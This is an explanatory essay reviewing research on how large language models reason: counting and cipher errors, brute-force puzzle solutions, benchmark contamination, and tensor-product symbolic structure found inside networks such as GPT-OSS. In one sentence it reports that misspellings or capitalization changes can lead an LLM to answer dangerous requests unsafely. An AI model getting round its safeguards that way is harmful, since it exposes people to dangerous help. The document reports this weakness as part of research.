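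Models often guessed round numbers when counting far beyond their limits. GPT-4 similarly succeeded at counting 30 letters but failed at 29. A preference for common numbers could explain both results, but that link is an inference because Dai and Fan did not test how common each number is in training text. A person who had lost count might well guess a round number too.

### Insight or brute force?

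In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), including McCoy, examined the solutions that models wrote, rather than inferring the models' procedures from their errors as the cipher studies did. They collected the hardest mathematics and logic puzzles from Braingle, a public puzzle website. Members of a college mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics and 236 logic puzzles.

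In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. OpenAI's o3 worked out from the first two clues that Sandy's and Sue's amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, but then tried every possible value to find a pair that fit the third.

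The problem has a shorter, algebraic solution. Call the first digit of Sue's amount d and the rest R. If the amount has six digits, it equals 100,000d + R, and Sandy's equals 10R + d. Putting these into the ratio gives 65R = 499,993d. Since 499,993 is 13 × 38,461, this simplifies to 5R = 38,461d, so d must be 5 and R must be 38,461. Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615. o3 found this solution when the researchers told it to avoid brute force.

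With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematics puzzles and 68.4% of the logic puzzles. It used brute force on 9.5% of the mathematics puzzles where the human solution did not. The figure was 31.2% for DeepSeek's V3, an ordinary LLM, and 14.0% for its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so the difference is probably due more to training than to size. Asking for rigorous mathematical reasoning and adding a hint lowered o3's figure to 3.7%.

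Models used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solutions they could not summarize accurately. This suggests that they sometimes used it because they could not work out the insight. Han and her colleagues also suggest that training may be responsible, since it rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it.

These figures depend heavily on o3, which judged every model's solutions, including its own, for correctness and use of brute force. The researchers checked its correctness verdicts on 20 solutions from each model and found no mistakes. A more serious problem is that Braingle publishes its answers, so a model that had seen a puzzle during training could reproduce an elegant solution without having had the insight. The team took the models' imperfect scores as a sign that such contamination was limited, but the models could still have reproduced published answers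 to the puzzles they got right.

Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new problems. Each puzzle in ModeLing, a 2024 collection by Chi and colleagues, gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate more sentences. The creators wrote the puzzles themselves rather than taking them from past Linguistics Olympiads, as *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) notes, and chose languages with very little text online. According to *UNVEILING* (2025), the best LLM scores were 40% to 60% on ModeLing and some other fairly easy puzzles, and 25% on problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad.

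New puzzles do not remove the risk completely. *UNVEILING* tested GPT-4o on puzzles without their example sentences and discarded those it could still answer, which were 7 of 48 from ModeLing and 22 of 45 from LingOly, another collection. GPT-4o may have answered these without having seen them before, by guessing well or knowing something about the languages.

If researchers had the training text, they could search it. This is the practical reason for McCoy's complaint about "LLM-ologists", which could also be made about his own studies of GPT-4, o1 and o3. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that she gave up on a new benchmark after GPT-3 because testing such a model amounted to "product testing for free". McCoy kept testing commercial models, but mostly to check predictions about how training shapes LLMs in general.

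### Do the mathematical successes count against the embers account?

By 2025 the argument about LLMs had moved on to reasoning models. A July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes how evidence accumulated on both sides. Apple researchers reported in "The Illusion of Thinking" that reasoning models suffered "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Then AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

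Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author of the "Sparks" paper and now at OpenAI, told the magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Tal Linzen, McCoy's coauthor on the HANS study, runs a lab that published results similar to Apple's. He said an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. An old model's average failure rate and a new model's proof can both be real, because they are evidence about different questions.

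The role of the chain of thought is also in dispute. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, found that replacing a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt its performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain. That result seems to contradict the asterisk test on GPT-4, but GPT-4 had not been trained to use such filler, and Prabhakar and colleagues had pointed out that models can learn to use it if developers train them to.

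No comment by McCoy on the Olympiad medals or the 2026 proofs turned up in the search, so what the embers account implies about them has to be inferred. McCoy and his coauthors claimed that improbable answers are harder for LLMs than equally complex probable ones, which a proof cannot test without a suitable comparison. The successes do rule out a cruder claim, which McCoy and his coauthors never made, that LLMs can produce only familiar answers to familiar problems. An LLM limited in that way could not have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

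A new proof may also be less improbable than it seems. Any long text has a tiny probability as a whole, so a model's success depends on whether it gives a correct next step a higher probability than the wrong alternatives. Someone who has read a lot of mathematics may find each line of a new proof fairly natural given the lines before it. Each line could likewise be fairly probable for an LLM, whereas nothing in the letters "xcbrou" makes a final "w" likely.

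Reinforcement learning gives a more direct reason to expect success in mathematics. Developers can check many mathematical answers automatically and reward the right ones, which gives the model an objective besides predicting text. McCoy and colleagues wrote in the o1 study that a full teleological analysis must consider every kind of optimization applied to a system. In terms of Bayes' rule, reinforcement learning could sharpen a model's estimate of how well each candidate answer fits the problem, reducing the influence of the prior. The prior would then matter mainly on problems where that estimate is still poor, which is roughly what happened when the researchers gave o1 harder tasks.

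Kambhampati also attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to the ease of checking answers, but he thinks the models are doing "approximate retrieval", which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. The cipher study gives some reason to doubt that this is a complete explanation, because GPT-4's errors grew with the number of operations. But GPT-4 is much older than the models that produced the proofs, so the study is weak evidence about them.

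The second objective makes the account more plausible but harder to refute. If its defenders attribute every success to reinforcement learning and every failure to next-word prediction, no result could count against it. A fairer test would follow one model through its reinforcement learning and measure whether the gap in accuracy between probable and improbable answers closes. The test would need matched problems hard enough that the model still makes mistakes. Researchers could run it on an open model whose training text they can search, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo.

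## Looking for symbols inside the networks (2025–2026)

The cipher and counting experiments used only a model's inputs and outputs. McCoy's recent work looks inside open models, whose developers publish the numbers that define them, to study a puzzle older than LLMs. People have long described language, logic and arithmetic using symbols, which are separate units that combine according to rules. For example, linguists draw a sentence as a tree of words, and "If P, then Q" has the same form whatever P and Q stand for. A neural network has no obvious units of this kind. It represents a sentence with vectors, long lists of numbers that mean little to a person reading them, yet LLMs do well at language, logic and arithmetic. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Chicago, McCoy suggested that vectors and symbols "may not be as incompatible as they seem".

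McCoy has looked for symbolic structure in neural networks since graduate school. In the 2019 paper *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Paul Smolensky reported finding it hidden in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In a 2022 essay, "Neurocompositional computing", Smolensky, McCoy and three colleagues argued that human-level intelligence needs both compositionality, which means building complex ideas from reusable parts, and the continuity that vectors provide.

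### Do minds need symbols?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case for symbols in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind that builds both thoughts from the same symbols will automatically have this property, called systematicity. They saw nothing in neural networks to guarantee it, and concluded that a network could account for thought only by implementing a symbol system, much as a chip runs a program.

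*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern networks weaken this case. McCoy is one of its five equal authors. LLMs can combine ideas that probably never appeared together in training, such as by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also produce sentences with new structures, as the copying study found. If networks without built-in symbols can do these things, the same abilities in people are weaker evidence that human thought is symbolic.

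Griffiths and his coauthors still give symbols an important role, because the networks learned from language and computer code, which have symbolic structure, and people also grow up surrounded by such material. They use symbols to describe the problem that a mind or a network has to solve, and neural networks to describe how it solves the problem. These are different levels of analysis in Marr's terms, so the two descriptions need not compete.

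The article also lists weaknesses in the networks. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead an LLM to answer a dangerous request unsafely. LLMs learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that little text are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues left open how symbolic the networks are internally, but guessed that they fall between a full symbol system and no symbols at all. They called for research on the networks' internal workings.

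### How a vector can keep words in order

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) proposed that networks learn, without being designed to, a kind of representation that Smolensky had described in 1990 as a way to build symbols into a network.

Many researchers who study the insides of networks assume that each concept has its own vector and that a network combines concepts by adding their vectors. In one of the paper's examples, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. A network could avoid this by learning unrelated vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need a new vector for every word in every position.

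Smolensky's solution, the Tensor Product Representation (TPR), describes a structure as a set of fillers in roles. The fillers are the elements, such as "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the roles are their positions, such as subject, verb and object. Each filler has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which gives a grid of numbers. The formula for the whole structure is:

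W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Σ adds up the grids for all the filler-role pairs. W then stretches and rotates the sum into a vector of the right size, and b shifts that vector.

The simplest case in the paper is a pair of letters. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent A, B and C, and the vectors [1, 0] and [0, 1] represent the roles "first" and "second". In CA, the C contributes 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0] and the A contributes 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1], for a sum of [3, 1]. AC gives [1, 3], so the sum now depends on the order of the letters.

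In a real network, W and b would disguise this pattern. As an invented example, suppose they turn any pair [x, y] into [x + y + 5, x − y]. CA becomes [9, 2] and AC becomes [9, −2]. The letters are hard to read from those numbers, but no information is lost because later parts of the network can reverse the change.

The formula also restricts which vectors the pairs can have. Before the disguise, changing AA to CA adds [2, 0], so changing AB to CB must add [2, 0] too. A network that gave each pair an arbitrary vector would not follow this rule, so the hypothesis can fail and is worth testing.

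### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

The team's test, DISCOVER, extends the method that McCoy and his coauthors used in 2019. Their running example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. Its encoder turns the list Q M Z into a single vector, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q.

The researchers first guess what the roles are. They then adjust the formula's filler vectors, role vectors, W and b until its output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's and count how often the decoder still produces the whole reversed list.

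When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder was correct at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Using only positions from the left gave poor results, as did ignoring order. The formula also did worse when the researchers defined roles by a letter's neighbours, even though it then had 729 roles instead of 21, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the success of the combined positions.

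The two-sided positions also worked for four network designs trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists, with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in every combination. The formula without order worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. This suggests that DISCOVER does not find positions where a network has no need for them.

The researchers then studied seven open LLMs: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. An LLM produces a vector for every token at each of its many layers, so they started with the full stop at the end of a sentence, by which point the model has read all the words. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network did this perfectly from either the LLM's vectors or the formula's.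 With more varied sentences, roles for word positions worked better than roles for grammatical positions, so the full stop's vector seems to store mainly word order.

That experiment could not show whether the LLMs themselves use the structure. To find out, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks in four domains: arithmetic, logic, code and language. It solved problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms and predicted the output of short Python programs. It also turned active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions.

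The team replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with the formula's at all 25 layers, but only for the parts of the input that varied, not for the fixed instructions. The best roles described a token's place in the task, such as "adjective modifying the object". With these roles, GPT-OSS scored almost the same with the formula's vectors as with its own. The largest difference was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

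### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Because a TPR is a sum, researchers can edit one part of it by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another. For example, when GPT-OSS receives "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers can subtract "clever" as the subject's adjective and add it as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS then behaves as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

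They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, which produced the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some of the results were:

| Edit | Intended effect | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | The answer changes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | GPT-OSS gives the other function's output | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98.0% |
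| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | The phrase describes the subject | 89.2% |

Editing a token's vectors was usually enough to change which word or number filled its position. Moving something to a new position worked much less well unless the team also edited other tokens' vectors. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in one place but spread the sentence's structure across several.

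Successful edits could also have worked because GPT-OSS had an unrelated vector for each word in each position and DISCOVER had memorized them all. To rule this out, the team trained DISCOVER without certain pairs of word and position. For example, the training data might include "scientist" as an object but never as a subject, and DISCOVER would then have to approximate a sentence in which "scientist" is the subject.

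If the vectors for different positions were unrelated, DISCOVER could at best place the familiar words and order the rest at random. Three unfamiliar pairs can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so a random order would be right one time in six. DISCOVER did substantially better than chance in nearly every case, except for arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small networks trained to interleave letters. This is the paper's best evidence that the networks build their representations from reusable parts.

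The test does not show that the networks can handle new combinations themselves, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included sentences with scientists in every grammatical position. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to convert sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may organize its representations in this orderly way only for combinations that appeared in its training data.

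### Nearly symbolic

McCoy and his coauthors favour limitivism, a position Smolensky proposed in 1988, which holds that neural networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. They reject the two conclusions that cognitive scientists have usually drawn from the success of neural networks. Eliminativists think it shows that theories of the mind can do without symbols. Implementationalists think a network can succeed at symbolic tasks only by running a true symbol system.

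One reason is that their edits worked about 90% of the time, whereas a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. Another is that the separate network reconstructed complex sentences correctly 71% of the time from the real full-stop vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% of the time from the formula's imitations, although it had trained only on the real ones. The researchers' explanation is that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula produces a clean one.

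McCoy compared the way LLMs grasp symbolic structure to looking at a pointillist painting, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026). Up close, the viewer sees only dots, but patterns appear from further away. The dots presumably correspond to the numbers in a vector.

This gives symbols a larger role than *Whither symbols* did. The 2025 article used symbols mainly to describe the problem, while the 2026 paper also finds an approximate version of them in the representations a network uses to solve it. The two positions are compatible, but they affect the old debate differently, because a network that has learned something close to symbols is poor evidence that intelligence can do without them.

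McCoy also argues, in *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), that the success of LLMs does not settle the dispute in linguistics between usage-based and generative theories, because a language model can embody either kind. In usage-based theories, people learn a language mainly from the statistics of how others use it, while in generative theories they are born with a predisposition towards certain formal structures. McCoy's paper is a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which presents LLMs as support for usage-based theories.

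His main example is a 2020 experiment on the structure of syllables. McCoy and his collaborators trained a network on many artificial languages that fit a generative theory, which biased it toward such languages. It could then learn a new one from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data, so it had acquired the theory's strict rule as a strong bias. McCoy leaves open whether existing LLMs have picked up similar biases from their design or from training on computer code.

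In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) also reject the idea that learning statistically from strings of words prevents a system from being linguistically competent. They caution against treating the research of 2026 as the limit of what linguists can learn from language models.

### From representation to reasoning

None of this shows that LLMs reason by following symbolic rules. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a bird's feather rather than explaining how feathers grow. They do not claim that a network ever computes a tensor product, and they leave for future research the question of how it uses these vectors.

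The formula only partly explains how the model does the arithmetic task. It adds a separate contribution from each number in its position, and it has no term for two numbers multiplied together. When GPT-OSS worked out −2 + 3 × −4 from the formula's vectors, it must have done the multiplication in a part of the network that the researchers had left running. The results show that the model had the right numbers in the right places, but not whether it then followed a rule, recalled a memorized product or did something else.

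The researchers also supplied the roles themselves. In the coding task, for instance, their program determined which letters belonged to which variable before the formula produced any vectors. The results are good evidence that GPT-OSS's vectors contain this information, but they do not show how GPT-OSS obtained it.

Other work has looked at the processing more directly. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al.) describes three steps, which can be illustrated with the invented sequence "sun, moon, sun; cup, hat", which should continue with "cup". Early layers convert the words into abstract variables, giving A, B, A and then A, B. Middle layers predict that the next variable is A, and later layers look up the word that A stands for. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky et al.) describes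 transformers built to run symbolic programs exactly. Smolensky et al. note that this shows what a transformer can compute but not what it will learn from data.

Symbolic representations do not guarantee correct answers. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, and the formula's vectors gave nearly the same score. Such representations could also exist alongside the probability effects from the *Embers* experiments. Researchers could test whether a model's vectors differ more from the formula's for improbable sentences.

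The evidence also comes from fairly small models and simple inputs. The team chose LLMs that fit on a single graphics processor, and the GPT-OSS experiments alone took more than 3,000 hours of processor time. The strongest commercial models are closed, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis on them. The team found the structure in every type of network it tried, so those models may well have a similar structure, but that is an extrapolation.

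McCoy and his coauthors suggest that the brain might use TPRs too, but say that someone would have to look for them in brain recordings. A study in *eLife* gives some reason for caution about extending the result to people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human brains track who did what to whom* that the study found that LLMs and human brains differ in how they represent pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

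The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* offers a rival account of what symbols are for. It treats symbol manipulation as a skill that people acquire with effort, and gives more weight to the flexibility of the networks that learn it. The DISCOVER results partly fit this view, because the models acquired their symbolic structure through training. But the results do not show whether that structure underlies the models' abilities or is one of many useful things a flexible learner picks up.

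Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can accept the same results. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) points out that the original dispute was about what explains systematic behaviour, not whether a network could show it, and that a symbolic theory explains such behaviour by default. A TPR describes the pattern in a trained network, but the team has yet to explain why training produces that pattern.

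Removing the small departures from the formula may help to decide between these views. A model should work at least as well without them if they are only noise, but worse if they carry the shades of meaning that symbols miss, as McCoy and colleagues think is possible. Removing them did little harm in the six GPT-OSS tasks, but those tasks have exact answers and suit symbols well. A harder test would be to make the same substitution while a model interprets a metaphor or judges the tone of a letter.
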